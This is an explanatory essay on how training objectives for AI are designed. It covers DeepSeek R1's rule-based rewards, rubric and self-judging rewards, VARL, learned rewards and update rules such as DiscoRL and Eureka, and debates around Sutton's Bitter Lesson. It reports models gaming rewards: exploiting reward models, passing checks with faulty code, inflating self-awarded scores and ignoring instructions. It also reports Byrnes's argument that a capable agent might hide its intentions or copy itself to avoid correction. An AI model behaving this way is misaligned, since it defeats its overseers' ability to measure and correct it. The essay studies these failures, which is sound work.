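The advantage takes the place of the score in the policy gradient. Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and answers with a negative one less likely. With four answers per question and a reward of 1 for a correct answer, the results look like this:

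| Rewards | Mean | Standard deviation | Advantages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 0, 0, 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | +1, −1, −1, +1 |
| 1, 0, 0, 0 | 0.25 | 0.43 | +1.73, −0.58, −0.58, −0.58 |
| 1, 1, 1, 1 | 1 | 0 | 0, 0, 0, 0 |
| 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0, 0, 0, 0 |

A correct answer gets more weight when it is rare. If all four answers are correct or all four are wrong, the model learns nothing from the question, so the useful questions are those it solves only some of the time. Larger groups help with hard questions. If the model solves a problem 5% of the time, four attempts include at least one correct answer 19% of the time, and 16 attempts, the number DeepSeek used, do so 56% of the time.

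Dividing by the standard deviation works better with a check than with a reward model. Suppose a reward model scores four answers 7.01, 7.00, 7.00 and 7.01. Their advantages are +1, −1, −1 and +1, the same as if a check had scored them 1, 0, 0 and 1, even though the difference may come from a trivial choice of words. When a check gives two answers different scores, one passed and the other failed.

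### Why DeepSeek avoided reward models

Guo and colleagues say they did not use neural reward models on reasoning tasks because they had seen policies exploit such models during large-scale training. Retraining the reward models to keep up would also have taken more computing power and complicated the process.

Training for reasoning involved far more answers than human raters could score. R1-Zero trained for 10,400 steps with 512 answers per step, about 5.3 million in total. Stiennon and colleagues had needed thousands of hours of raters' time for about 65,000 comparisons of summaries. An automatic check takes little compute and gives the same answer the same score every time. A confident tone or a flattering remark also has no effect on whether an answer of 204 matches the correct answer.

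The team published only limited evidence of exploitation. *DeepSeek-R1* shows one training run in which the reward from a helpfulness reward model rose while the policy got worse at competitive programming. That reward model was trained only on questions that did not require reasoning, so the run does not show that a reward model built for mathematics would also fail. The run does fit the pattern that Gao and colleagues had measured.

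DeepSeek's checks were also partly machine-made. For some programming problems, a language model wrote programs that generated test inputs, and the team kept the tests that caught faulty solutions.

### What the checks left out

R1-Zero occasionally mixed English and Chinese in the same answer, which made its reasoning harder to read. The reward gave it no reason to keep to one language. When the team trained R1 itself, they therefore added a third rule:

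language reward = words in the target language / all words

In a test on a smaller model, this rule kept the language consistent and left mathematics scores about the same, but it slightly lowered programming scores. The team accepted this drop because people prefer answers they can read.

R1-Zero was also weak at writing and general questions, which the checks did not cover, so R1's training had four stages. The table shows accuracy on the AIME and results on AlpacaEval 2.0, in which a language model compares answers to everyday requests with those of another system.

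| Stage of training | Source of the training signal | AIME 2024 | AlpacaEval 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero, for comparison | Written rules | 77.9% | 24.7% |
| 1. Fine-tuning on a few thousand readable solutions | Examples | 59.0% | 50.1% |
| 2. Reinforcement learning on reasoning tasks | Written rules, including language | 74.0% | 55.8% |
| 3. Fine-tuning on about 800,000 selected answers | Examples | 78.1% | 62.1% |
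| 4. Reinforcement learning on all kinds of task | Written rules and reward models | 79.8% | 87.6% |

The last stage brought back rewards learned from preferences, using one reward model for helpfulness and another for safety. Written rules still scored mathematics and code. This stage lasted 1,700 steps, but the team used the reward models only in the final 400 because it found that training on them for longer could lead to reward hacking. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), a survey since updated to cover R1, argues that preference rewards became feasible only after the earlier stages had made the model's reasoning solid.

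In the last stage of training, the AlpacaEval score rose by 25 points and the AIME score by less than two, so the reward models seem to have provided a training signal that the checks could not. An earlier DeepSeek model, rather than people, chose between the answers in the 66,000 pairs used to train the helpfulness reward model. A language model also judged AlpacaEval, so part of the gain there may reflect what language models prefer.

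### Solving problems as a proxy for understanding

A correct answer can itself be a proxy. On September 11, 2026, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, the best-known prize in mathematics, published a statement. Tao (2026), one of the signatories, posted it as *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*. They accept that language models can now solve major open problems in many fields, but they object to AI companies using such problems as a benchmark. They say solving problems is only a tool and a proxy for the real aim, conceptual understanding.

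According to 第一财经's Chinese news report *25位菲尔兹奖得主联合警告* (2026), 25 Fields medallists fear that producing true-or-false verdicts ever faster will destroy the conditions in which ideas develop. They argue that in the past, whoever solved a famous problem had usually found a new idea or method, which other mathematicians then discussed and simplified until students could learn it from a textbook.

Solving hard problems used to be a good proxy for understanding because people could rarely solve one without understanding something new. Training on final answers does not preserve this connection, because a solution that opens up a field earns the same reward as a calculation that nobody can follow. The medallists were writing about benchmarks rather than training rewards, but problems with checkable answers are convenient for both.

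Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician and AI researcher at Google DeepMind, disagrees in Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to "A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics"* (2026). Nguyen argues that the meaning of mathematical understanding has always changed. The classification of finite simple groups takes up thousands of pages, more than any one mathematician can fully absorb. Nguyen says it may take "a village of mathematicians" to interpret an AI system's results, as it sometimes does with human work. Nguyen agrees that the value of mathematics lies in understanding, so the dispute is about whether people will still interpret results once they have the answer. Neither side has a way to score understanding, so companies measure solved problems instead.

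### Gaming a check

Policies exploit written checks too, usually because the check covers only part of the task. *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (Verma, 2026), an engineer's account of training models with verifiable rewards, mentions a reward that rose for 1,302 steps while accuracy fell. In Wen and colleagues' experiment, the reward for programming was a written check, and the models learned to pass it with faulty programs.

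### Written principles and rubrics

*Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* (Gibney, 2025) reports that by September 2025 researchers were trying to extend R1's methods beyond mathematics and programming. Most tasks have no answer key, so one solution is to write down part of the standard for judging answers and have a language model apply it.

Yuntao Bai and colleagues at Anthropic had introduced an early version, Constitutional AI, in December 2022. People wrote a short list of principles, such as preferring the less harmful of two answers. A language model criticised and rewrote its own answers using these principles, and the team fine-tuned it on the results. The model then compared pairs of answers using the principles, and the team fitted a reward model to its choices. Trained models therefore determined how the human-written principles applied to each answer. People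 still compared answers for helpfulness.

A rubric is more specific, because it can list criteria for a single question. In 2025 Anisha Gunjal and colleagues proposed using rubrics as rewards, with a language model as the grader. Plesner, Northcutt and colleagues (2026) give a common formula in *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough*:

reward = total weight of the criteria that the answer meets / total of the positive weights

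For a question about chest pain, a rubric might give 5 points for advising an emergency call, 3 for asking when the pain began and 2 for clear language, and subtract 4 for recommending a medicine without asking about allergies. An answer that advises the call in clear language but also recommends a medicine without asking about allergies scores (5 + 2 − 4) / 10 = 0.3. People write the criteria, weights and formula, and a learned model judges whether the answer meets each criterion.

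The wording of a criterion determines how much the judge has to know. *QUBRIC* (Zhang, Feng et al., 2026) compares two criteria for an answer about why water expands when it freezes. A judge can confirm that the answer mentions hydrogen bonding just by reading it, but has to know the science to confirm that the explanation is scientifically accurate.

In QUBRIC, a language model also writes the rubrics, by comparing answers from stronger models with answers from the policy. People write only its instructions. A vague question such as "explain machine learning" has too many good answers for a precise rubric, so a model first rewrites it as a specific scenario. QUBRIC then keeps questions that the policy passes between 20% and 50% of the time, since with group-relative scoring the policy learns little from questions that are too easy or too hard.

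Zhang and colleagues trained the same starting model with several rewards. IFEval tests whether answers follow exact instructions that a program can check, such as a word limit. In Arena-Hard, a language model compares the quality of answers.

| Reward | IFEval | Arena-Hard, difficult requests | Arena-Hard, creative writing |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 84.0 | 71.0 | 51.6 |
| Written checks on format | 89.4 | 63.8 | 42.5 |
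| Reward model, with a length penalty | 79.6 | 71.4 | 42.3 |
| Rubrics for the original questions | 80.4 | 68.6 | 51.2 |
| Rubrics for rewritten questions | 82.3 | 76.5 | 58.9 |

Training on handwritten checks improved performance on tasks that a program could check and worsened it on the rest. Training on rubrics had the opposite effect, but only with the rewritten questions. When the reward model was used without its length penalty, answers exceeded the tests' length limits, and the score on difficult requests fell to 25.8.

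### Models that judge their own answers

A developer can avoid running a separate judge by having the policy grade its own answers. Dash, Clavier and colleagues (2026) tried this in *Soft-SVeRL*, using checklists that a language model wrote for each request. If a request asked for three bullet points, a mention of Paris and no use of the word "travel", an answer that met two of the three requirements earned two-thirds of the reward.

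Training on checklists raised IFEval scores by up to 11.1 points when a separate model judged the answers. When the policy judged its own answers without safeguards, its score fell from 73.9% to 55.1% within 400 steps, while the reward it gave itself went up. Because the same network wrote and judged the answers, training could raise the reward just by making the judge more lenient, and eventually the judge approved almost everything. The researchers prevented this by also training the judge on examples with known verdicts and adding a penalty for approving too much. The formula and the penalty are written by hand, while trained models produce the checklists and verdicts.

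Another way to prevent this collapse is to grade the model's judgments with a check written by hand. In *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a model to judge whether its own solutions to mathematics problems were right. The reward came entirely from a hand-written rule that checked each verdict against an answer key. Half of the solutions in each batch were wrong, so a model that always approved would have been right only half the time.

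This training also made the models better at solving problems, although it never rewarded them for solving one. The largest model, with about 7 billion parameters, averaged 38.4% on six mathematics tests. After ordinary training on correct answers, it averaged 38.9% but used about four times as many tokens. Ordinary training did not reliably improve self-checking, and one of the three models became worse at judging another model's solutions.

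### A check multiplied by a discriminator

A check can also work together with a discriminator like those in adversarial networks. In VARL, the method that Damani, Puri and colleagues (2026) present in *Right in the Right Way*, the discriminator learns to tell the policy's outputs from human ones, and the reward is

reward = (1 if the answer passes the check, otherwise 0) × (probability that a person wrote it)

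People write the check by hand, while the discriminator learns its probability from human examples. Because the formula multiplies the two, a wrong answer always earns 0. A correct answer earns 0.8 if the discriminator is 80% sure that a person wrote it, and 0.1 if it is only 10% sure. If the formula added the check and the probability instead, a wrong answer rated 90% likely to be human-written would earn 0.9, almost as much as the 1.1 for a correct answer rated 10% likely. Verma likewise recommends making other rewards depend on correctness when a policy starts to exploit a sum of rewards.

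Damani and colleagues tested the method on three tasks:

- **Fixing bugs.** VARL raised the share of programs that passed their tests from 50% to 65% and kept its edits about as small as those of human programmers. Training on the tests alone was also accurate, but that model rewrote whole programs, even though its instructions told it not to. Training on the discriminator alone kept the edits small but did not improve accuracy.
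- **Writing stories.** A language model preferred VARL's stories to human ones 22% of the time, up from 2%. There is no program that can check a story, so another language model took the place of the check. Both halves of the reward were therefore learned.
- **Solving number puzzles with a deliberately faulty check.** Training on the check alone led the model to exploit the fault. With VARL, true accuracy rose from 20% to 60% with little cheating, presumably because cheats did not look like human solutions.

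People still decide what the discriminator compares. For bug fixes, the researchers first removed the model's reasoning, because the human examples had none. For stories, they used short descriptions instead of the full text, so the discriminator could not rely on superficial differences in wording. The method also needs human examples, and it could discourage a correct solution that no person would have thought of.

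### How accurate does a judge have to be?

Plesner and colleagues tested judges of varying quality on medical, legal and financial questions with rubrics. They screened 52 language models as judges, chose 12 to train small policies, and had three much more expensive models grade the results. Policies trained with Gemma 4 26B as the judge scored on average only one point below those trained with the best judge tested. Gemma 4 26B cost about $0.45 per 1,000 medical tasks, compared with about $133 for Claude Opus 4.6, one of the three expensive graders.

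Judges that agreed more closely with the expensive graders did not always train better policies. On the medical questions, GPT oss 20B agreed with those graders more often than Grok 4.20 did, but the policy it trained scored 0.37, compared with 0.46 for Grok's. But one very weak judge left the smallest policy well below its starting level, and Qwen3 8B, a fairly accurate judge, did the same to the policies it trained. The researchers could not afford to train a policy with the expensive graders, so the study doesn't show whether those graders would have produced better policies.

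Group-relative scoring may explain part of the tolerance. If a judge gives every answer 0.2 too much, the group's mean rises by 0.2 as well and the advantages stay the same. Random mistakes weaken the signal without reversing it. Suppose a judge compares two answers, giving 1 to the one it prefers and 0 to the other, and picks the better answer with probability p. The advantages are +1 and −1, so the better answer's average advantage is

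p × 1 + (1 − p) × (−1) = 2p − 1

If a judge's mistakes are random, being right 90% of the time still gives 80% of the full signal. The signal falls to 20% at 60% accuracy and to zero at 50%. Below 50%, training favours the worse answer. If the mistakes follow a pattern, a policy can learn to exploit them.

The rubrics in Plesner and colleagues' study probably made the judges' work easier. Experts had already broken down a good medical or legal answer into separate criteria, so a cheap judge only had to decide whether an answer met each one. The study did not test judging without a rubric, where a judge has to decide which answer is better overall. A better model could help with that, but so could experts, if they managed to write down more of what they look for.

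## Can a machine design the reward or the learning rule itself?

Demonstrations, comparisons and expert rubrics all depend on people saying or showing what a good result looks like. A program can also find an objective by search, without anyone demonstrating a task or judging an answer. In the search's inner loop, a learner trains on a candidate objective. In the outer loop, a program scores the trained learner on some final measure, keeps or adjusts the candidates whose learners did best, and repeats.

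The best objective for training a learner can differ from the measure used to judge the result. Suppose a learner has a single setting that starts at 0 and works best at 3. The objective sets a target, and each training step moves the setting half the remaining distance to it. With a target of 3, one step only gets the setting to 1.5. The best target is therefore 6 if the learner has time for just one step, and about 3.003 if it has time for ten.

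### Rewards for a limited agent

Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009), in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, turned this idea into a definition. For a given agent and a given range of environments, the optimal reward is

r* = the reward r that gives the highest average F(the agent's life when it learns from r)

The fitness function F scores the agent's whole life. The idea is modelled on evolution, which favours animals that reproduce but gives them rewards such as the pleasure of eating.

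In one experiment, a simulated agent lived on a grid of 36 squares with food in one corner and water in another. Its fitness rose by 1 for each time step it was not hungry. Drinking did not raise fitness, but a thirsty agent could not eat. The food and water changed corners from one life to the next, so each agent had to learn where to go. The researchers tested 3,240 reward functions, with each life lasting 75,000 steps.

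| Agent's condition | Fitness gained | Best reward found |
|---|---|---|
| Hungry and thirsty | 0 | −0.05 |
| Hungry, not thirsty | 0 | −0.01 |
| Not hungry, thirsty | 1 | 1.0 |
| Not hungry, not thirsty | 1 | 0.5 |

The best reward included a penalty of 0.04 when a hungry agent was also thirsty, although fitness didn't depend on thirst. Every reward that beat the best purely fitness-based one had such a penalty. Without it, an agent that finds water gets no benefit until it has also walked back to the food and eaten. In theory, the agents would eventually learn the best policy anyway, so the penalty mainly helps them learn it within their short lives, as reward shaping does. But unlike potential-based shaping, the penalty can also change which policy is best. Some rewards made drinking so attractive that the agents ate too little.

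The obvious reward, 1 for not being hungry and 0 otherwise, did very badly. Singh and colleagues suspect that it gave agents too little reason to explore. Because the agents began with value estimates close to 0, a small negative reward for hunger soon makes every action they have tried look worse than the ones they haven't, so they try something new.

In another experiment, food came in boxes, and in one version the boxes were empty for the first half of the agent's life. The best of 54,000 rewards made opening boxes attractive in itself, so agents practised on empty boxes and could get the food as soon as it appeared. Psychologists would call this intrinsic motivation, or doing something for its own sake.

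### Learned losses and update rules

Trying every candidate is practical only in tiny worlds. For larger searches, researchers give the loss function its own adjustable numbers, η, and calculate how changing them would affect the learner. If θ stands for the learner's weights, one round looks like this:

inner step: new θ = θ − α × (gradient of the learned loss)

outer step: new η = η + β × (effect of η on the new θ) × (effect of the new θ on the final score)

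Here α and β are the step sizes, and the product in the outer step is a meta-gradient. In the example with one setting, a target of 4 moves the setting to 2 after one step. Raising the target by 0.1 would move the setting to 2.05, which is closer to 3, so the outer step raises the target.

*Learning to Optimize for Reinforcement Learning* (2023) describes a series of such projects, including a learned loss from 2018 that made agents learn much more efficiently. The designers of that loss tested it on robot simulations similar to those they had used to find it. In *Discovering Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2020), Oh, Hessel and colleagues searched for an entire update rule, including what an agent should predict and how it should learn from its predictions. The search produced a rule with its own alternative to a value function. Although the search used only toy environments, the rule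 also worked reasonably well on Atari games.

A larger version from Google DeepMind appeared in *Nature* in 2025 as *Discovering state-of-the-art reinforcement learning algorithms*. On the project's website, Oh, Kemaev and colleagues (2025), in *DiscoRL*, describe the method:

1. Each agent has a policy and also outputs a set of numbers to which nobody has assigned a meaning.
2. A separate neural network, the meta-network, takes in the agent's outputs and rewards and defines the loss for training the agent.
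3. The meta-network starts with random weights, so at first its loss is useless.
4. Many agents train with the same meta-network, each in its own environment. Meta-gradients adjust the meta-network so that the agents earn more reward.
5. The researchers then freeze the meta-network and use it to train new agents from scratch.

The learning rule has two versions. The search for Disco57 used 57 Atari games. The search for Disco103 used the same games plus ProcGen, a set of games with randomly generated levels, and DMLab-30, a set of three-dimensional tasks.

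Disco57 scored 13.86 on the Atari games, more than any earlier hand-designed rule, according to *[Paper Notes] Discovering state-of-the-art reinforcement learning algorithms* (2026). This score averages the middle half of the results, on a scale where random play scores 0 and a human player scores 1. Because the search used the same games, the score doesn't show how well the rule works elsewhere. Better evidence comes from games the search didn't use, which included Crafter (a survival game) and NetHack (a dungeon game) for both versions, and ProcGen for Disco57. Oh and colleagues report that DiscoRL beat or was competitive with the best existing methods on several benchmarks, and that it improved as they added more varied environments.

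The outputs that had no meaning at first also came to carry information about what would happen a moderate time ahead, such as large rewards and how unpredictable the policy's choices would become.

An independent test in *GREMLIN* (Gaspard, 2026) gave more mixed results. It compared Disco103 with DQN, a hand-designed method from 2015, on six games and control tasks. Disco103 did better on two and worse on four. One of the wins, in the Atari game Seaquest, was small compared with the variation between agents. Gaspard used small networks that read the game's memory instead of the screen, and trained them for 4 million steps. These conditions were far from those of the original search, but a rule meant to replace hand-designed ones should ideally work under them too.

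Gaspard also ran a small search of the same kind on 16 games whose workings came from random neural networks. The resulting rule did better than an untrained one on all 26 test games, but it lost to DQN on all six that were designed by people. The search used 225 million steps of experience, compared with about 34 billion for Disco57, so the losses may be due to the size of the search or the choice of games.

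Researchers are now applying the approach to new settings. *Discovering Update Rules for Opponent Shaping in General-Sum Games* (2026), for example, learns an update rule for repeated games between agents whose interests partly conflict. But Goldie, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *How Should We Meta-Learn Reinforcement Learning Algorithms?*, found a severe lack of comparisons between methods for learning such rules, so there is little evidence about which works best.

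DiscoRL learned a loss function, while the games supplied the reward throughout. The learned loss can make an agent better at earning points, but it doesn't change how the games award them.

### Rewards written by language models

Language models can write rewards as ordinary computer code. Ma, Liang and colleagues (2023), in *Eureka*, cite a survey in which 92% of reinforcement learning researchers and practitioners said they designed rewards by trial and error, and 89% said the results were less than ideal. Eureka automates this trial and error with GPT-4:

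1. GPT-4 receives the source code of a simulation and a description of the task, and writes 16 reward functions.
2. Reinforcement learning trains a policy on each one that runs.
3. A fitness function that comes with the task scores the policies.
4. GPT-4 receives the best reward function, together with a summary of how each of its parts changed during training, and writes 16 new versions.

A run had five rounds, and the researchers did five runs per task, for a total of 400 reward functions. One reward, for turning an object in a robot hand, ended up as

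reward = 0.5 × (closeness to the desired angle) + 0.3 × (closeness of the fingers to the object) − 0.2 × (penalty for spinning too fast)

Eureka's rewards did at least as well as those the tasks' designers wrote on 24 of 29 simulated robot tasks. Many had little in common with the human rewards, especially on hard tasks. Removing the summary of the reward's parts lowered the average score on one group of tasks by 29%. Eureka also helped train a simulated hand to spin a pen.

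The comparison favours Eureka because it selected its reward from hundreds of attempts using the same measure on which that reward was later evaluated. But it also favours the human rewards, because the benchmark's makers had tuned the training settings for them. The result supports using Eureka in place of trial and error where a good final measure already exists.

Ma and colleagues acknowledge that the final measure "may not fully align with human intent". When they taught a simulated humanoid to run, they also tried replacing the automatic summary with a person's written comments. Of 20 people who watched videos, a large majority preferred the resulting gait to the one produced by the best automatic reward. It was slightly slower, but steadier and safer-looking.

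Eureka's successors mostly change the search procedure. *RF-Agent* (2026) arranges attempts in a tree and has the language model combine parts of high-scoring rewards. *$R^2E$* (2026) runs several searches in parallel and gives each a different role. *EvoNav* (2026) applies the method to robots that move among people, starting from a simplified hand-written reward. RF-Agent instructs the model to seek a higher "task score", and EvoNav's instructions include the metrics for judging a robot, so people still supply the final measure.

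### How original are machine designs?

The computer scientist Jeff Clune has predicted that learned pipelines will eventually beat hand-designed ones. That would require machines to do more than rearrange human ideas. In *When AI Designs AI*, Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested whether language model agents do this. They had six agents each do six tasks, such as identifying birds in photographs and forecasting the weather, with and without a collection of human papers and code. For each of the 72 combinations, the agent had 24 hours on one graphics processor and up to ten attempts.

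To compare designs, the researchers divided the human methods for each task into modules and listed the options people had used for each module. The distance between two methods was the number of modules in which they differed. A method that did not fit this structure counted as outside the design space.

| Agent-designed methods | Share |
|---|---|
| Same design as a human method | 45.3% |
| One module different | 28.4% |
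| Further away, but inside the design space | 23.1% |
| Outside the design space | 3.2% |

Agents matched or beat the best human result in ten of the 72 combinations, and eight of those were on one task, classifying emotions in text. On five of the six tasks, the best agent-designed method differed from a human one in at most one module. On the sixth, weather forecasting, it differed in three.

None of the 23 solutions outside the design space reached the top quarter for its task. If each had an independent one-in-four chance of doing so, the probability that all 23 would miss is about 0.1%. The solutions were not independent, because one agent could produce several similar ones, but the result still suggests that unusual designs did worse.

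The study tested whole prediction methods, so it bears only indirectly on the design of objectives. Ten attempts are also few for a radical idea, which may need much refinement to work. Longer searches have found less familiar designs, including some of Eureka's rewards. *Discovering Multi-Agent Learning Algorithms with LLMs* describes how Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, which repeatedly rewrites and tests programs, found unintuitive learning algorithms for games with hidden information that beat the best existing ones. Originality may therefore depend on how many candidates a system can test, and testing many requires a reliable final measure that takes little compute.

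### The regress argument

A search can find an objective only if something else tells it which candidates are good. This leads to a regress:

1. A search keeps an objective because learners trained on it do well on some other measure.
2. That measure came either from people or from another search.
3. If it came from another search, that search needed a measure too.
4. An engineer can build only a finite number of levels, so the measure at the top came from outside the search.

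| Search | What it finds | Measure at the top |
|---|---|---|
| Singh and colleagues | A reward | Time steps without hunger |
| DiscoRL | A loss function | Rewards from the games |
| Eureka | Reward code | The task's fitness function |

Some methods that appear to do without a top-level measure still rely on rewards that someone designed. In *Meta-Gradient Reinforcement Learning with an Objective Discovered Online*, Xu, van Hasselt and colleagues had an agent discover its own objective while it learned, using only its experience, which included such rewards.

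Evolution is a better counterexample, because nobody chose reproduction as the measure that shaped animals' rewards. So the argument proves only that the top measure comes from outside the search, not that a person must have chosen it. In practice, engineers choose that measure for the systems they build. Even if they let a language model pick it, they still choose the model and its instructions.

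The argument is also consistent with machines doing most of the design. For Eureka's 20 two-handed tasks, people had only to supply a test for success as the top measure, while the rewards beneath it had several parts and carefully chosen weights. No such test exists for a letter from Santa Claus, so the top measure there would have to come from people's judgements or a model of them.

A search for a reward or learning rule does not correct a bad measure for judging the candidates, and it may make that measure's effects worse. If a search ranked candidate rewards by the boat's CoastRunners score, it would favour whichever reward led the boat to learn to circle in the lagoon soonest.

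### Rewards that adapt to the user

Silver and Sutton (2025), in *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, propose a system in which the reward keeps changing after training begins. They argue that rewards based on human judgement limit an agent, because raters assess an action without seeing its consequences and may reject a strategy that is better than they realise. They suggest using "grounded" rewards, such as exam results or carbon dioxide levels, which come from the agent's environment. People can supply grounded rewards too, for example by reporting how a cake tasted after eating it rather than judging it from the recipe.

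A single grounded signal would make a poor goal for a general assistant, so Silver and Sutton suggest a neural network that chooses and combines signals to suit the user. If a user asks to get fitter, the reward might depend on heart rate, sleep and steps taken. The user also reports how satisfied they are, and this feedback adjusts the network. Silver and Sutton describe this as two levels of optimisation, with user feedback as the top-level goal and grounded signals below it.

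The proposal therefore fits the regress argument. The reward adapts, but designers chose user feedback to guide it, and they must also decide what to ask users and how often. If they asked only for immediate reactions, like the thumbs-up ratings in the GPT-4o update, the network could learn to choose rewards that encourage flattery.

Grounded signals can also be poor proxies, as the CoastRunners score was. Silver and Sutton answer that people can correct a bad reward as they notice its effects. In their example, the reward of an agent told to make paperclips would change when people showed concern, long before the agent used up the Earth's resources. They add that this does not guarantee perfect alignment.

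The two levels run at very different speeds. A watch that records heart rate every minute produces about 10,000 readings for each weekly satisfaction rating. A little human feedback can therefore guide a great deal of learning, but an agent can also pursue a bad reward for a long time before anyone corrects it.

In *The era of experience has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes (2025) agrees that agents will learn mainly from experience but thinks this plan for their rewards would fail. Byrnes considers a reward that combines 100 signals, with user feedback setting the weight of each. Choosing the weights more cleverly does not help if every combination would lead a very capable agent to do something dangerous. For instance, an agent rewarded for a user's fitness might prefer to force the user to exercise.

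This objection assumes that every available reward is dangerous, which Byrnes supports with examples rather than a proof. Silver and Sutton's network could also represent more than a weighted sum, and Byrnes admits to guessing at the details of a vague proposal. Still, Silver and Sutton do not identify a reward that would be safe for a very capable agent to maximise. Byrnes thinks such a reward probably exists but that nobody has found it.

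Byrnes also doubts that people could keep correcting the reward. Developers already fix bad behaviour by editing rewards and retraining, and Byrnes expects this to keep working for some time. But an agent that plans well enough would see a future correction as an obstacle to its current goal, and might hide its intentions or copy itself elsewhere to avoid it. OpenAI met no such resistance from the GPT-4o update when withdrawing it.

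## Does the history of AI show a steady move from design to learning?

*The Bitter Lesson* (Sutton, 2019) argues that, over 70 years of AI research, general methods that exploit computing power have been the most effective in the long run, by a large margin. Many people take this short essay as proof that learning always replaces design, but its claim is about computing power.

### Sutton's cases

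The argument starts from the price of computation, which has fallen exponentially. Someone with a fixed amount of computing can improve a program mainly by adding human knowledge. But in slightly more time than a typical project takes, far more computing becomes available. Built-in knowledge therefore helps at first, but progress then levels off, and a method based on search or learning overtakes the hand-built one.

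| Field | What researchers built in | What overtook it |
|---|---|---|
| Chess | Understanding of the game's special structure | Deep search, in 1997 |
| Go | Human understanding of the game | Search and self-play, about 20 years later |
| Speech recognition | Words, phonemes and the human vocal tract | Statistical models, then deep learning |
| Vision | Edges, simple solid shapes and SIFT features | Deep networks |

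Only some of this history is about learning. Sutton acknowledges that learning played little part in Deep Blue's win at chess. His essay contrasts computation with human knowledge, and it counts search and learning equally as ways of using computation.

### Clune's extension

In *AI-GAs*, Clune (2019) argues that AI research moves from design to learning in three stages. Researchers first try to program a whole system by hand. When that proves too hard, they hand-code some components and let machine learning combine them. Once they have enough data and computing power, they let machine learning produce the entire system, which usually works better. The clearest case is computer vision, where the hand-coded features SIFT and HOG belong to the middle stage.

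Clune expects the parts of machine learning that people still design by hand to be learned too. He proposes algorithms that would learn the network's architecture, the learning algorithm and the environments in which an agent trains. Evolution produced human minds without a designer, which shows that such a process can work, but it needed an enormous amount of computation. Clune is very uncertain about the timing and expects hand-designed systems to be more useful in the near term, as SIFT and HOG were before 2012.

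The results since then are mixed. DiscoRL, a reinforcement learning rule that was itself learned, beat hand-designed rules on Atari games. In 2019, a network found by automated search also held the record on ImageNet. But people designed the transformer, the architecture behind ChatGPT, by hand.

### Chung on structure and computing power

In a 2024 *Stanford CS25* lecture, Hyung Won Chung explains why hand-built methods can be the right choice for a time. Chung says the same money buys about ten times as much computing every five years, and uses "structure" to mean any assumption that people build into a model. A method with a lot of structure does well with little computing and then levels off. A method with less structure starts badly but overtakes it later, though one with too little may not work at all on today's machines. The best amount of structure therefore depends on the computing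 available, and researchers should remove structure as computing grows. Chung thinks they seldom do, because they can publish a paper for adding a clever component but not for removing one.

One of Chung's examples is the original 2017 transformer, which had separate weights for its input and output. This made sense for translating English into German, but in a chatbot each answer becomes part of the next input, so there is little reason to keep the weights separate.

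### Do these arguments apply to objectives?

In each of Sutton's cases, both sides agreed on the goal, whether it was to win a game, transcribe speech or identify an object. They competed over how to reach it. Because they shared a goal, people could tell which method had won. The cases therefore can't show that a learned goal is better than a written one.

Mistakes in a program's goal are also harder to detect than mistakes in its knowledge. A chess program with a bad opening built in will lose games, and someone will notice. But if the programmer gets the goal wrong, the program will score its failures as successes.

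Clune comes closer to the question, listing learned losses among the things an algorithm could discover and noting that generating an environment includes generating its reward function. But something must then score the environments, and Clune writes of this problem, "I do not have an answer". Clune thinks it is unrealistic to define intelligence and reward environments that increase it, partly because a test of intelligence gives no guidance until a learner is already fairly intelligent. IQ tests, for example, would be useless for selecting among bacteria.

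Clune prefers an open-ended search that keeps producing new challenges, in the hope that people will recognise general intelligence when it appears. In POET, an early project of this kind, a program invented obstacle courses for a simulated robot and kept those that were neither too hard nor too easy. Agents learned to cross the courses, but people wrote the rule that decided which courses to keep.

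Chung's curves don't carry over to objectives either. Too much structure in a method makes progress level off, whereas a bad objective can make results decline, as Pan and colleagues found when they trained larger networks on flawed rewards. A correct objective never becomes a bottleneck. Winning, for example, is still the goal of chess however fast computers get. More computing power is a reason to check an objective more carefully, but not a reason to learn the objective instead, since learned rewards also fail under heavy optimisation.

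One of Chung's examples does show a measure of success influencing a design. Chung's team at Google fine-tuned two kinds of language model on 1,832 academic tasks, and the kind with separate input and output weights gained more, which surprised the team. Chung suspects that this was because the tasks had long inputs and short answers, which suited that architecture. The tasks' creators had avoided long answers because nobody could grade them, so the difficulty of grading may have led to that architecture's larger gain.

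Katherine Bailey raised the question of goals in *The Wrong Classroom* (2019), a reply to both Sutton and his critics published within days of his essay. Her main point, as given in Dynamically Typed's *A Turing Award for deep learning*, is that the metric and the end goal match in speech recognition and computer vision but not when the goal is as vague as "solving intelligence". Sutton's evidence comes from fields with good metrics, so it is weakest for the tasks that led developers to use learned rewards.

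Sutton has since treated the reward as something an agent is given. When asked in the 2025 interview *Richard Sutton* (Patel) what a general agent's reward would be, he answered, "The reward function is arbitrary". He said that it is winning for a chess player and may be getting nuts for a squirrel. He would also add a reward for understanding the environment better.

In July 2026 Sutton left John Carmack's company, Keen, to start his own laboratory (Constantin, 2026, *Richard Sutton leaves Carmack to start his own AI lab*). That month he described a planned design called OaK at a conference in China. According to 胡 (2026), in *图灵奖得主理查德·萨顿*, an OaK agent would set its own subproblems, such as learning to control some feature of its surroundings, but would still learn from actions, observations and reward. The agent would therefore choose its own intermediate goals, while the main reward would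 still come from outside.

### The critics

The roboticist Rodney Brooks answered Sutton within about a week in *A Better Lesson*, arguing that deep learning moves human work elsewhere rather than removing it. People still design the network, collect the training data and use labels to specify what the system should learn. Brooks calls leaving out this work "sleight of hand". He also objects to the energy use, comparing the 2,500 or so watts used by a self-driving car's computers with the 20 watts used by a human brain.

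Brooks's main example is convolution, in which a network applies the same small filters all over an image. This builds in the idea that an object can appear anywhere. Brooks thought that making a network learn this would be pedantic and would take an enormous amount of computation. In 2020 Alexey Dosovitskiy and colleagues at Google tried an image network with much less of this structure. It did somewhat worse than convolutional networks after training on about 1.3 million images, but better after training on 300 million. The result supports Sutton's view of architecture and fits Chung's curves well. But the large data set still came with labels, so the result doesn't refute Brooks's point about human work.

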